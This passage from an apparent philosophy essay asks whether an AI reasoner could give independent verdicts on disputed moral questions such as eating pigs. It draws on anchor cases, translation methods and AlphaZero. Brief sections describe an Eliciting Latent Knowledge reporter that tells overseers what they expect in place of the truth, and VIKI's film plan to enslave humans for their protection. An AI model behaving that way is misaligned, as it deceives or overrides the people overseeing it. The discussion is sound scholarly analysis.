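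Susan Hurley illustrates this order with an analogy to colour. Nobody could have the general concept of colour without a concept of some particular colour, such as red. Likewise, perhaps nobody could understand *good* without understanding some particular ways of being good, such as courage or kindness. But it is also doubtful that anyone could have the concept *red* without knowing that red is a colour, so the analogy fits better with the view that neither kind of concept comes first. Roberts attributes such a view to Hurley, on which ethical concepts get their sense from their places in a network.

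If either view is right, a reasoner couldn't have the concept *bad* without some thick concepts, but these could differ from ours. Bees see ultraviolet light but not red, so a bee clever enough to have the concept of colour could have learned it from colours that no human has seen. Similarly, the reasoner might come to understand *bad* through concepts like "nerl". It would then have to learn *cruel* from us as an additional concept, as the bee would have to learn *red*.

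G. E. M. Anscombe raised a different doubt, about whether every thinker would arrive at the concept *wrong*. In "Modern Moral Philosophy" (1958), she argued that the moral "ought" and "wrong" come from a belief in divine law. Christians took wrong acts to be acts that God had forbidden. Many philosophers later gave up the belief but kept the words, as if people had abolished and forgotten criminal courts but still called one another criminals. She said that Aristotle had managed without such a concept, and that we would do better to ask whether an act is untruthful, unchaste or unjust.

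A reasoner with no human history seemed earlier to be more likely to arrive at *wrong* than at *chaste*, because *wrong* describes so little. If Anscombe is right, *wrong* may also depend on a particular history, so humans might have to teach the reasoner the concept it was meant to start from. Her advice to use words like *unchaste* and *unjust* instead would not help, since the reasoner is even less likely to share those concepts. But people can still use a concept without holding the beliefs that produced it. People who have never believed in God argue about whether eating meat is wrong, and they don't seem confused about what they are asking.

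Linguists offer some support for treating *bad* and *wrong* differently. Anna Wierzbicka and her colleagues have looked for meanings that every human language can express. Their list of about 65 includes GOOD and BAD but not "right" and "wrong", which Wierzbicka considers peculiar to English in important ways. Her method carries some of the risk that the translator of "vek" faced, since a linguist who looks for the best match for BAD will usually find one. Even if every human language can express BAD, humans feel pain and bring up children, and a reasoner that does neither might have no use for the concept.

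If the reasoner has BAD but not *wrong*, people could try asking it whether eating animals is bad. Things that nobody does, such as earthquakes and toothache, can also be bad, so people would have to ask whether it is bad that someone eats animals. A yes would give them a reason to stop, but they could believe it and still not know whether people who eat animals are doing anything wrong.

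## Fixing the subject by agreed cases and leaving disputed ones open

The third proposed middle way is to teach a reasoner the word "wrong" by example. People describe acts that hardly anyone disagrees about, such as torturing a prisoner for fun, and tell the reasoner which are wrong. The reasoner learns from these *anchor cases* which question people are asking. None of the cases involves eating animals, so the reasoner has to decide for itself whether that is wrong.

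This proposal gives up conceptual independence to keep verdict independence. If it works, premise 5 of the dilemma is false, because a reasoner could take a moral concept from humans and still judge independently. The verdicts on the anchor cases can be ordinary moral beliefs, as long as nearly everyone holds them, so the proposal doesn't require moral fixed points.

### How thermometers got their scale

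A thermometer works in a similar way. Its maker marks 0 where the liquid stands in melting ice and 100 where it stands in boiling water, then divides the distance between the marks into equal parts. With only those two readings fixed in advance, the thermometer can measure other temperatures, such as that of a bath.

Choosing a thermometer's two fixed points took a long time, according to NYU's lecture notes on Hasok Chang's *Inventing Temperature*. Edmond Halley complained in 1693 that every workman marked his thermometers by his own standard. People proposed the greatest heat of summer, melting butter, the cellars of the Paris Observatory, and the hottest water in which someone could hold a hand still. Several of these vary with the year or the person.

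The boiling point of water varied too, though it had seemed a better choice. Water boils at a lower temperature when the air pressure is lower, so a Royal Society committee formed in 1776 recommended a standard pressure. Jean-André De Luc spent four weeks shaking the air out of a flask of water, and found that it then didn't boil until about 112°C. Henry Cavendish preferred to measure the temperature of the steam instead. A century later John Aitken found that even steam could cool below its usual temperature without condensing if the air contained no dust. The steam point had seemed fixed because people had always measured it in ordinary, dusty air.

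Moral agreement can also depend on unstated conditions. Nearly everyone thinks it is wrong to break into a stranger's cabin, but many change their minds if the intruder would otherwise freeze to death. Whoever chose the anchor cases would have to look for such conditions and state them, as the committee did with air pressure.

Chang also asks how anyone could tell that a point was fixed before there were thermometers. His answer is that people began with their own sense of hot and cold. They used it to judge simple instruments that showed only which of two things was warmer, and used those instruments to find fixed points for a numerical scale. The instruments could then correct the sense of touch. If someone holds one hand in hot water and the other in cold, then puts both in lukewarm water, the water feels cool to the first hand and warm to the second, but the instrument shows the same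 temperature for both.

Anchor cases could be open to correction in the same way. A reasoner that learned the word "wrong" from 40 such cases might conclude that people were mistaken about two of them. If it disagreed with people about 30, they would have to wonder whether it had learned what the word means.

### Where the comparison fails

The verdict on an anchor case can be false, whereas the number assigned to a thermometer's fixed point is simply chosen. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Measurement in Science* points out that the zero of the Celsius scale is arbitrary in principle, although finding usable fixed points took complicated experiments. Nobody can be mistaken in calling the temperature of melting ice 0. But people who agree that an act is permissible can all be mistaken, and a bias of the whole species could produce such agreement. The reasoner would then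 learn from false examples.

Temperatures also come in an order, so a bath warmer than ice and cooler than steam lies somewhere between 0 and 100 degrees Celsius. Killing a pig for food has no comparable place between torturing a prisoner and mending a coat, because it differs from each in several respects.

Fixing 0 and 100 doesn't determine even the readings between them. The NYU notes reproduce Chang's figures for thermometers filled with mercury, alcohol and water. All three agree in ice and in boiling water, but when the mercury shows 50, the alcohol shows 44 and the water 26. To find out which is right, people would have to know how each liquid expands with temperature, which they could discover only by measuring temperature. Chang calls this the *problem of nomic measurement*.

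### Five verdicts and two principles

A more general version of this problem is that the same evidence can support incompatible predictions. Nelson Goodman invented the word "grue" in the mid-twentieth century to show this. The emeralds people have seen so far fit "All emeralds are grue" as well as "All emeralds are green", but the two statements predict different colours for emeralds first seen after a certain date.

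Saul Kripke applied the idea to rules in 1982, in a book on Ludwig Wittgenstein. Suppose someone has only ever added numbers smaller than 57. Their answers fit both addition and *quaddition*, which gives the ordinary sum when both numbers are below 57 and 5 otherwise. Asked for 68 + 57, they say 125. Kripke's sceptic asks what makes 125 the right answer, since nothing in their earlier answers favours it over 5. Scholars disagree about whether Wittgenstein meant this, so they attribute the argument to "Kripke's Wittgenstein".

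Rules like quaddition look contrived, but the problem also arises for moral principles that people might really hold. Here are two, with humans counted as animals:

*Suffering principle:* An act is wrong if and only if it makes an animal suffer for somebody else's pleasure or profit.

*Harm principle:* An act is wrong if and only if it makes an animal's life go worse for somebody else's pleasure or profit.

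| Act | Agreed verdict | Suffering principle | Harm principle |
|---|---|---|---|
| Torturing a prisoner for fun | wrong | wrong | wrong |
| Setting fire to a cat for fun | wrong | wrong | wrong |
| Stealing a pensioner's savings to buy a boat | wrong | wrong | wrong |
| Hurting a dog to pull a thorn from its paw | not wrong | not wrong | not wrong |
| Pulling up a carrot for soup | not wrong | not wrong | not wrong |
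| Painlessly killing a contented pig to eat it | disputed | not wrong | wrong |

The suffering principle permits killing the pig because it feels nothing, but the harm principle forbids killing it because it loses years it would have enjoyed. A reasoner could learn either principle from the five agreed verdicts.

Adding an anchor case doesn't solve the problem. Nearly everyone thinks it is wrong to kill a hermit painlessly in his sleep for his watch. That verdict rules out the suffering principle, but a third principle fits all six verdicts. It forbids making any animal suffer for someone else's pleasure or profit, and it forbids shortening the life of an animal that makes plans for years ahead. The hermit makes such plans and the pig presumably doesn't, so this principle again permits killing the pig.

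This can continue indefinitely. In the earlier count of 20 moral questions, settling 8 left 4,096 possible sets of answers to the other 12, all consistent with those 8. Anchor cases can rule out an answer about the pig only if something else limits which principles the reasoner may consider.

### What could choose between the principles

Choosing the simplest principle that fits rules out quaddition and *grue*, but the suffering and harm principles are about equally simple. Goodman also pointed out that simplicity depends on vocabulary. Speakers who had "grue" and its counterpart "bleen" as basic words would need to mention a date to define "green". Mathematicians can measure a rule's complexity by the length of the shortest computer program for it, and changing the programming language changes that length by at most a fixed amount. That amount hardly matters over millions of observations,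 but with six verdicts it could decide which principle counts as simplest.

If wrongness is a reference magnet, the reasoner's word might stand for wrongness whichever principle the reasoner adopts. But the reasoner's verdict about the pig could still be false.

On Kripke's reading, Wittgenstein holds that someone counts as adding if their answers agree with other people's. The same test works for "wrong" in the anchor cases, but it gives no result for the pig because people disagree about it. The reasoner could therefore give either answer about the pig and still count as using the word correctly. The proposal needs this result about meaning, but it doesn't help the reasoner decide which answer is true.

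The reasoner could also use its own moral judgment. It might ask whether torturing the prisoner is wrong only because of his pain or also because of what he loses. It might then consider whether lost years matter to a pig that never expected them. If it adopts the harm principle as a result, human opinion about pigs hasn't settled its verdict.

A designer who makes a reasoner favour simple rules influences its conclusions without telling it anything about pork. This influence becomes a problem if designers try several methods and keep the one whose answer they like. They can prevent this by choosing the method before asking the disputed questions, just as a translator should choose a word for "vek" before looking at the test cases.

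A nineteenth-century experiment suggests a further check. Henri Victor Regnault looked for a type of thermometer whose members at least agreed with one another. Mercury thermometers disagreed. When an air thermometer showed 350°C, a mercury thermometer made of crystal showed 360.5°C and one made of ordinary glass showed 354°C. Air thermometers did much better. Two that he filled to different densities agreed to within about 0.3°C.

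People could likewise teach several copies of one reasoner with different sets of anchor cases, then compare their conclusions about the pig. If the answers varied with the cases, the people who picked the cases would in effect be deciding the question. If the answers agreed, that influence would be small. But the agreement could come from the copies' common design, so it wouldn't show that the answer was right. Regnault's method had the same limitation. According to the NYU notes, several types of thermometer might each have been consistent yet differed from one another.

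### How much freedom to allow

Marcus Arvan, in *Mental Time-Travel, Semantic Flexibility, and A.I. Ethics*, argues that moral words cause trouble for a machine whether it has little or much freedom to interpret them. Kant held that we must never treat people merely as a means, and programmers might interpret this strictly, as a rule against initiating physical force against anyone. A machine that followed this rule could not drag somebody off an unsafe bridge. The programmers could add an exception, but people have never agreed on a complete list of exceptions to any moral rule. Arvan concludes that every strict interpretation will sometimes make the machine do what most people consider immoral.

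More freedom leads to a different problem, which Arvan illustrates with the film *I, Robot*. A computer called VIKI has to prevent humans from coming to harm. It notices that free humans fight wars and commit crimes, so it decides to enslave them for their own protection. Its programmers could have ruled out this interpretation. But Arvan imagines a crisis like the one over Cuba in 1962, in which temporarily enslaving people is the only way a machine can prevent a nuclear war that would kill everyone. He thinks this would be morally required, so a complete ban on enslavement would again be too strict.

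Machines could instead learn what moral words mean from how people behave. Arvan expects that they would also learn to steal and murder, and perhaps do so on a larger scale than we do because they would be more capable.

Using agreed cases as anchors combines the first two approaches. The reasoner has little freedom about the agreed cases and a great deal about the others, so it could face the problems of both approaches. The verdict "Enslaving people is wrong" would exclude VIKI's plan, but Arvan's nuclear crisis shows that it is too general to serve as an anchor. The anchor would have to be a particular act of enslavement, described in detail, and the reasoner would then be free to judge other such acts differently.

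This freedom is less dangerous in a witness than in a machine that acts, because people can consider the witness's answer before anyone acts on it. But if they reject every answer that appals them, the witness can't correct them about anything that matters.

Arvan proposes that machines work out the meanings of moral words as he thinks humans do, by imagining possible pasts and futures and negotiating with other people. He expects them to make better choices than humans do "by our very own lights". That may suit a machine that works for people. But if the reasoner had to keep negotiating what "wrong" covers until people were satisfied, those people could end up deciding the disputed cases for it.

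### What sharing the concept costs in evidence

Someone who wants independent evidence can ask how much weaker a verdict is as evidence when the reasoner learned from humans. Let A again be the claim that eating animals is wrong. Suppose the reasoner's human teachers have said "yes" to A, and someone who has taken their opinion into account is still 50% confident of A. When the reasoner judges for itself, it is right 80% of the time. Let *c* be the chance that it instead just repeats the human "yes".

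If A is true, the reasoner says "yes" whenever it repeats the humans, and also in 80% of the cases where it judges for itself:

P(yes | A) = *c* + 0.8(1 − *c*)

If A is false, it still says "yes" whenever it repeats the humans, and by mistake in 20% of the other cases:

P(yes | not-A) = *c* + 0.2(1 − *c*)

Since A and not-A were equally likely beforehand, the probability of A after a "yes" is the first number divided by the sum of the two:

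P(A | yes) = (0.8 + 0.2*c*) / (1 + *c*)

| *c* | P(yes given A) | P(yes given not-A) | P(A given yes) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.80 | 0.20 | 0.80 |
| 0.5 | 0.90 | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| 0.9 | 0.98 | 0.92 | 0.52 |

The value of the verdict falls quickly. To leave someone at least 70% confident, *c* can be no higher than 0.2.

The formula doesn't include where the reasoner got its concept. One reasoner might learn "wrong" entirely from human anchor cases and never come across an opinion about eating animals. Its *c* would be 0, and its "yes" would raise the probability to 0.80. Another might develop the concept alone, then read an opinion poll about meat and repeat the result nine times out of ten. Its "yes" would raise the probability only to 0.52, although it had more conceptual independence. Sharing the concept weakens the evidence only if learning it makes the reasoner more likely to repeat the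 human verdict.

For the anchor cases, *c* is close to 1 because people told the reasoner the answers. Its verdict that torturing the prisoner is wrong therefore gives them almost no new evidence that they were right.

If the reasoner's teachers had instead said "no", its "yes" could not have been a repetition. The two probabilities would be 0.8(1 − *c*) and 0.2(1 − *c*), and the probability of A after a "yes" would be 0.80 for any *c* below 1. A verdict that contradicts the reasoner's teachers is therefore as strong as evidence as it would be if the reasoner never repeated them. This is less reassuring for language models, because their training text contains the opinions of vegetarians as well as meat-eaters, and a model that condemns eating meat may be repeating the vegetarians.

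### Whether the reasoner is reliable

The calculation assumed that the reasoner is right 80% of the time when it judges for itself. People would need a way to check this without using the disputed question. Someone who eats pork might think, "Eating pigs is fine, so a reasoner that condemns it must be unreliable," and could dismiss any critic in the same way. Christensen (2011), in *Disagreement, Question-Begging and Epistemic Self-Criticism*, therefore holds that we must assess those who disagree with us independently of our own initial reasoning about the disputed matter.

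Adam Elga's *Reflection and Disagreement* (2007) supports a similar requirement with an example. Two friends judge the winners of a long series of races and never learn the official results. If one of them were 70% confident of being right whenever they disagreed, then after enough disagreements that friend would become almost certain of being the better judge, with no evidence except the disagreements themselves. Elga thinks this is absurd. He argues that the weight we give an adviser should depend on how likely we would have thought the adviser to be right, setting aside our own reasoning about the question. He concludes that we should give equal weight to people we consider as reliable as ourselves. *More hope for conciliationism* (2025) describes the reception of such views as largely negative, but critics can reject Elga's conclusion without approving of the pork-eater's reasoning.

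Being independent of a disputed moral question doesn't require giving up all moral beliefs. Vavova argues in *Debunking Evolutionary Debunking* that if we set aside every moral assumption, including that pain is bad, morality could be about anything, and we couldn't tell whether anyone was likely to be mistaken about it. Similarly, she says, we can test our eyes against our ears, but if we distrust all our senses at once, we have nothing to test them with. Even the suspicion that evolution has biased our morality usually relies on moral beliefs. For example, people who say evolution misled us by making us distrust those who look different are assuming that racial discrimination is wrong.

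One could reply that learning where a belief came from can be reason enough to doubt it. Someone who learns that a hypnotist gave them a belief about an American president should doubt it even before checking the facts. But doubting human judgment is no reason to trust the reasoner. If people had no moral beliefs they were willing to rely on, they could not tell a wise reasoner from one that answered at random.

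Vavova (2014) concludes in *Moral Disagreement and Moral Skepticism* that the more fundamental a disagreement is, the less it should trouble us. A friend who shares our other moral views and differs only about abortion gives us good reason to reconsider. Clarisse, a homicidal sociopath who disagrees with us about every moral question, gives us no such reason, because once we set aside everything we disagree about, we have no grounds for thinking her as likely to be right as we are. If "vek" did mean *wrong* and the reasoner disagreed with us about nearly every act, it would be in Clarisse's position.

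Anchor cases can give people grounds for relying on the reasoner. People could teach it with some agreed cases and test it on 20 other agreed cases. Suppose they initially think it equally likely that the reasoner is 80% reliable on such cases or that it is guessing. If it then gets 16 of the 20 right, the odds are about 47 to 1 against guessing, so they should be about 98% confident that it is 80% reliable.

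However, this result applies only to agreed cases. In the pig example, a reasoner following the harm principle and one following the planning principle would both get all six agreed verdicts right but give opposite answers about the pig. People who knew only that their reasoner followed one of the two principles, and thought each equally likely, should give it a 50% chance of being right about the pig.

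If they test it on questions closer to the disputed one, such as fishing, leather and zoos, they run into a problem that Elga illustrates with abortion. Ann and a friend disagree about abortion, and Ann tries to assess her friend without using her own reasoning about it. But the two have also argued about whether humans have souls, whether doctors may withhold treatment from some terminally ill infants, and how important rights are. Ann thinks her friend was wrong about most of these, so she expects her to be wrong about abortion too. In arithmetic, by contrast, Ann can judge how good someone is at multiplication from their training and past results, without relying on her own answer to the disputed problem.

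A meat-eater who tested the reasoner on fishing and leather would be in Ann's position. If it condemned both, the meat-eater would think it unreliable and discount its verdict on pigs. If it approved of both, it would probably approve of eating pigs too. Elga likewise observes that we readily count friends with political outlooks like ours as equals, but that they seldom disagree with us. People who judged the reasoner this way would be most inclined to trust it when it was least likely to correct them. They could leave fishing and leather out of the test as well, but would then have less evidence about how it judges the treatment of animals.

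A better test would use questions that people once disputed and now agree about. The testers could give the reasoner anchor cases that nearly everyone accepted in 1750, describe slavery to it in plain factual terms, and ask whether slavery was wrong. If it answered yes, it would have gone beyond its anchor cases to a conclusion that people now think correct. If it did this for many such questions, the testers would have some reason to trust it on a question disputed today, without relying on their own view of that question. The test still assumes that present agreement is right, and would not show whether the reasoner could detect a bias that humans have never overcome.

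## Forming concepts separately and translating them afterwards

The fourth proposed middle way keeps conceptual independence, which teaching a reasoner the meaning of "wrong" from agreed cases gives up at the start. The reasoner forms its concepts alone, as the vek reasoner did, and people connect those concepts with their own afterwards. They could look for a human word that means the same as "vek", which works only if the reasoner has arrived at the human concept by itself. Or they could learn the reasoner's concept and start using it. This might help even if no human word matches. If it did, it would cast doubt on premise 3, that a reasoner without our concepts can't answer our questions.

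### Translation without parallel texts

Translation programs usually learn from parallel texts, such as the same speech in English and French, but nobody has a parallel text for "vek". In *A Theory of Unsupervised Translation Motivated by Understanding Animal Communication*, Goldwasser, Kalai and colleagues (2022) studied when a program could translate without parallel texts, with sperm whales as their motivating example.

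They first define a correct translation as one that matches what an imagined mermaid, fluent in both English and whale, would give. English has few words for sensing things by echolocation, so she might have to translate some messages as "something about echolocation". Likewise, an imagined translator fluent in both English and the reasoner's language might have to translate "vek" as "something about how acts turn out". That translation would be correct, but no one could learn from it whether eating pigs is wrong.

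An example from the paper shows how translation without parallel texts can work. An English speaker has four English sentences about which sea animals eat which, and three Welsh ones: *bwytaodd siarc siarc*, *bwytaodd eog bennog* and *bwytaodd siarc eog*. *Bwytaodd* is in every Welsh sentence and "eat" is in every English one, so they probably match. Only one English sentence names the same animal twice, the shark, and only one Welsh sentence repeats a word, *siarc*, so *siarc* probably means "shark". In the English sentences, sharks also eat salmon and salmon eat herring, so *eog* is probably "salmon" and *bennog* "herring". The method works because both sets of sentences describe the same food chain.

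Whales have no messages about smartphones, so a program can't expect translated whale messages to resemble ordinary English. Goldwasser and colleagues therefore give it a *prior*, which assigns each English sentence a probability according to how plausible it is as a translation. They suggest building one from a language model and a description of whales. The program considers many candidate translators and picks the one whose translations are most plausible taken together. If the recorded messages are x₁ to xₘ, *f* is a candidate translator and ρ is the prior, the program maximises

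ρ(*f*(x₁)) × ρ(*f*(x₂)) × … × ρ(*f*(xₘ))

Without a prior, a translator that consistently swapped one word for another would look as good as the correct one. Suppose a candidate translator renders the whale word for *reef* as "ocean basin". A message about a whale that just came back from the ocean basin would be plausible. But another message would mention a lot of sea turtles there, and turtles don't live deep in the ocean. The candidate could change "turtle" as well, but over enough messages it would keep producing absurd translations.

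How many messages are enough depends on how much the prior rules out. In one of the paper's two models, a fraction α of all sentences are nonsense in both languages. A translator that gets every message wrong produces what are in effect random sentences, so the chance that it gets through *m* messages without producing nonsense is (1 − α)ᵐ. If α is 0.1 and there are a million such translators, about 27 get through 100 messages, and almost certainly none gets through 200. More generally, the share of messages that the chosen translator gets wrong is very probably no more than a constant times

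ln *N* / (α × min(*m*, *T*))

Here *N* is the number of candidate translators and *T* is the number of different messages in the language. The error can grow with *N* because a lucky match is more likely with more candidates. For example, with 20 candidate English words for "vek", the chance of a good match by luck was 68%.

The other model uses networks of relations between concepts, such as the relation between sharks and salmon. Part of its error bound is proportional to log *n* / (α²*d*) and doesn't shrink however many messages the program has. Here *n* is the number of English concepts, *d* is the average number of relations per concept, and α now measures how closely the two languages agree about those relations. This part of the bound falls as *d* rises, so a richer language, with more relations per concept, is easier to translate. If α halves, each concept needs four times as many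 relations to keep this part the same.

Goldwasser and colleagues tested these results only on computer-generated artificial languages. The results also assume that the correct translator is among the candidates, and they don't show that a computer could find it in a reasonable time.

Even a very accurate translator could get "vek" wrong, because the bounds apply to the average error over all messages. Suppose the reasoner uses "vek" in one message out of 1,000, and a candidate translator mistranslates only those messages. With α at 0.1, that candidate has a 98% chance of translating 200 messages without producing nonsense. It could mistranslate every moral verdict while correctly translating messages about pigs, knives and weather.

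The prior can also hide moral disagreement. A prior built from human writing assigns higher probability to common human opinions, so the method works like the principle of charity. Suppose the reasoner calls slaughtering pigs *vek*, and everything else it has produced fits *wrong* and *messy* equally well. If the prior makes "Slaughtering pigs is messy" four times as probable as "Slaughtering pigs is wrong", the program will choose *messy*, and nobody will learn that the reasoner may have condemned the slaughter. The designers could prevent this by withholding all messages about animals from the program until they had settled the translation. They could also use a prior that assigns equal probability to all moral opinions, but the program would then have to identify the word for *wrong* by its connections with words such as "blame", "apology" and "excuse".

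Goldwasser and colleagues point out that two beings could talk through an inaccurate translator and both find the conversation natural. People who consulted the reasoner through such a translator might never discover the errors.

*Unsupervised Translation of Emergent Communication* (2025) applies translation without parallel texts to signals that artificial agents develop among themselves. Those agents are more like the vek reasoner than whales are. But researchers usually have them develop signals for picking out objects or pictures, so the signals contain no moral words to translate.

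### Matching the insides of two models

A translator could also work from a model's internal states instead of its messages. An *embedding* is a list of numbers that a model assigns to a text, and texts with similar meanings get similar lists. Two models' embeddings of the same text can look unrelated. *Harnessing the Universal Geometry of Embeddings* (Jha, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) presents vec2vec, a program that translates one model's embeddings into another's without needing examples of the same text embedded by both models.

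The program vec2vec trained on embeddings of a million passages from one model and of a million different passages from another. It learned to produce translations that a second program could not distinguish from genuine embeddings. The translations also had to preserve the distances between the original embeddings, and to be close to the originals when translated back.

The team tested the result by translating a passage's embedding and checking which of 8,192 genuine embeddings was closest to it. Across 20 pairings of models, the closest one belonged to the right passage between 82% and 100% of the time. But vec2vec needs many embeddings. For one pair of models, accuracy fell to 1% with only 10,000 embeddings from one of them, though 50,000 were enough for 81%. Training was also unstable, so the team ran it several times and kept the best version.

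Jha and colleagues see this as strong evidence that models of text converge on a universal structure. But these models had all learned from human writing, where "wrong" often appears near "guilty" and "sorry", so they probably place those words in similar positions. The training passages for vec2vec also all came from one collection of people's search questions and answers from Wikipedia. On medical records, which are very different, accuracy between models of different basic designs fell to between 1% and 60%. With CLIP, a model that had learned partly from images, accuracy ranged from 0% to 72%.

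The vek reasoner has read nothing written by humans, so it differs from these models much more than they differ from one another. If its internal structure still matched theirs, that would be strong evidence that it had formed some of our concepts. No one seems to have run an experiment of this kind.

### A translator that imitates its teachers

People might instead train a translator by rewarding it for correct answers. Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021) describe a problem with this in *Eliciting latent knowledge*. In their example, an AI system predicts what a security camera pointed at a diamond will show. A thief could tamper with the camera so that it still shows the diamond after the theft. The system might represent the theft internally while predicting a normal video.

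People therefore train a second program, the *reporter*, to read the system's internal state and answer "Is the diamond still there?" They train it on cases simple enough for them to know the answer. A reporter that translates what the system represents will get all of these right, but so will one that works out what a human would say after watching the video. Their answers differ only when the video would fool a human, and in those cases the trainers would reward the wrong answer. *ARC's first technical report*, the Alignment Research Center's announcement of the work, describes the core difficulty as learning to map between an AI's model of the world and a human's.

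The Alignment Research Center's *ELK prize results* describes a proposal to reward reporters whose answers change when the system's internal state changes, since a reporter that imitates humans could ignore most of that state. But the imitating reporter could use the state as a source of random numbers to pick one of the stories that a human would think consistent with the video. Its answers would then vary with the state without translating anything in it.

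A translator for "vek" could go wrong in the same way. The trainers would ask whether torturing the prisoner is wrong and whether mending the coat is, and reward the answers they agreed with. If the reasoner agreed with the trainers on both, a translator that reported the reasoner's verdicts and one that predicted human opinion would earn the same reward. The second would then answer a question about eating pigs with the trainers' own opinion, whatever the reasoner's verdict was.

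This weakens the evidence as much as if the reasoner itself had repeated its teachers' opinions, even though the reasoner may never have encountered a human opinion. An answer that contradicted the trainers would rule out simple imitation, but a translator could still have produced it by picking at random among opinions that some humans hold.

The moral problem is harder in one way. People can eventually walk into the vault and see whether the diamond is there, but they have no such way to check whether eating pigs is wrong.

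### What four grandmasters learned from AlphaZero

In the second approach, humans learn the reasoner's concepts. The best test case so far is AlphaZero, a program that learned chess by playing against itself. It was never trained on human games, but it became stronger than any human player.

In *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero*, McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues (2022) used a simple formula to try to predict human chess concepts, such as whether a player can capture the opponent's queen, from AlphaZero's internal states. For many concepts, the predictions became much more accurate as AlphaZero trained. A system can therefore come to represent many human concepts without learning them from humans, at least when it plays the same game as humans. However, the method can't show that AlphaZero uses these concepts to choose its moves. For some concepts, including an older chess program's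 measure of threats, the predictions later became less accurate as AlphaZero grew stronger.

Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, looked for concepts that humans didn't have. Before each move, AlphaZero explores many possible continuations and picks one. The team compared its internal states along the chosen continuation with those along worse ones. They treated a concept as a direction **v** in the space of these states, and looked for the simplest **v** for which, at every step *t*,

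**v** · **z**ₜ(chosen) ≥ **v** · **z**ₜ(worse)

Here **z**ₜ is AlphaZero's internal state at step *t*. A direction that passes this test may represent a goal of AlphaZero's plan.

Most of the directions were useless for teaching. To filter them, the team used as a student an earlier version of AlphaZero that chose the same move as its teacher in fewer than 20% of the positions illustrating a concept. They trained it on some of these positions and tested it on others, which eliminated 97.6% of the directions. The team then checked whether patterns from AlphaZero's games could reproduce each remaining direction better than patterns from human games could. This check eliminated 27.1% of the remaining directions. About 17 of every 1,000 directions would survive both stages.

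Four grandmasters took part, all current or former world champions. Each tried a set of puzzles, studied AlphaZero's solutions, and then tried new puzzles that illustrated the same concepts. Nobody named or described the concepts for them. An answer counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's.

| Grandmaster | Correct before | Correct after |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
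| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 |

The four players' combined score rose from 13 out of 52 (25%) to 24 out of 51 (47%). They improved on 8 of the 13 concepts, stayed the same on 3 and got worse on 2. Schut and colleagues call this a proof of concept, because the sample was very small and the puzzles varied in difficulty. The players may also have learned only to look for strange moves.

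In one puzzle, a grandmaster moved a bishop to a natural square. AlphaZero first moved it further, which provoked Black into advancing a pawn, and then brought it back to the square the grandmaster had chosen. The pawn's advance exposed the black king, so White could later give up the queen for a bishop and a knight. Players usually count a queen as nine points and a bishop and a knight together as six, so few would consider this trade. The grandmaster called another of AlphaZero's ideas in the same group "not natural".

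### New words for machine concepts

The grandmasters had no words for what they learned. Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim (2025), in *We Can't Understand AI Using our Existing Vocabulary*, argue that people should invent such words, because familiar ones are misleading. Researchers at OpenAI found a single unit in a model that tracked whether a text was positive or negative, and called it the "sentiment neuron", which suggests that the model has our concept of sentiment. Hewitt and colleagues would call the model's version "sentiment_M", with M for machine, as a reminder that it probably differs from ours.

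They also taught a language model some new words without changing the rest of it. Two of the words expressed human concepts of how long and how varied its answers should be. Another, "good_M", stood for the model's own standard of a good answer, and people could use it in requests to find out what that standard was. The name doesn't imply that good_M answers are good. A translator who wrote "wrong_M" for "vek" would likewise avoid assuming that such acts are wrong, but people would still have to find out whether they are.

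One objection is that existing words are enough, because people can always give a longer description. Hewitt and colleagues accept that this may be possible, but point out that it would be awkward to describe a house every time one wanted to mention it. Someone asking about pigs might not mind. A page-long explanation of "vek" would serve them as well as a single word if it let them work out whether vek acts are wrong.

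A new word is also useful only if people can learn what it means. Hewitt and colleagues borrow the psychologist Lev Vygotsky's idea that learners can do somewhat more with help than they can alone. Schut and colleagues chose world chess champions because they were the people most likely to be able to learn AlphaZero's concepts. A similar study in ethics would need people with exceptional moral judgment, but there is no equivalent of a chess rating to identify them, and choosing them would itself require a moral judgment.

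### What could take the place of winning

Suppose a team repeated the AlphaZero study with moral cases. Four ethicists agree with the reasoner on 13 out of 52 cases, study its verdicts, and then agree on 24 out of 51 new ones. In chess, a result like this probably means the players improved, because AlphaZero's wins are evidence that its moves are good. In ethics, the ethicists may have learned something from the reasoner or adopted its mistakes, and the scores would be the same either way. They might also have learned to predict its verdicts without changing their minds, just as people can learn to predict which heaps the Pebblesorters call correct without caring about heaps.

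AlphaZero and the grandmasters play chess by the same rules and have the same test of success. Human approval can't be the test in ethics, because a reasoner that succeeded by pleasing people couldn't correct them. The team could instead measure how well communities do when they follow the reasoner's advice, but they would have to decide whose welfare to count. A reasoner that permitted eating pork might score higher than one that forbade it if they counted only humans, because people enjoy pork, but it would probably score lower if they also counted pigs. So the choice of test would largely settle the question they wanted the reasoner to answer.

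Humans could test the factual part of a new moral concept by checking predictions made with it. The imaginary word "nerl" applies to acts that are bad because they leave a creature unable to expect anything to improve. Biologists could check whether pigs on a certain farm stop exploring, or stop responding when somebody opens a gate. If the reasoner predicted these changes better than the biologists could, they would have good reason to take its descriptions of pigs seriously, but they would still have to decide for themselves whether what it described was bad.

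In chess, a new concept helps with the old question of which move is best. A new moral concept can similarly help with the old question of which acts are wrong. The phrase "sexual harassment", which came into use in the 1970s, grouped together acts that many people had treated as flirting, bad manners or private misfortunes, and helped them see what those acts had in common. Many then judged the acts wrong, using a concept of wrongness they already had.

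"Nerl" could change people's answer about eating pigs in the same way. They would learn the word, notice something about pig farms that they had overlooked, and decide whether that made the farms wrong. The reasoner would not have answered their question, so premise 3 would still be true of it. It also wouldn't be a second witness, because nobody would have to take its word for anything. Its independence would matter mainly because the reasoner had noticed something humans had missed.

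A concept closer to *wrong* would be less helpful. If the reasoner's word guided action in the same way as our word "wrong" but was true of different acts, as in Eklund's Alternative, people who learned it would have two concepts to guide their actions. They could learn from the reasoner that eating pigs is *wrong\** and still not know whether it is wrong.
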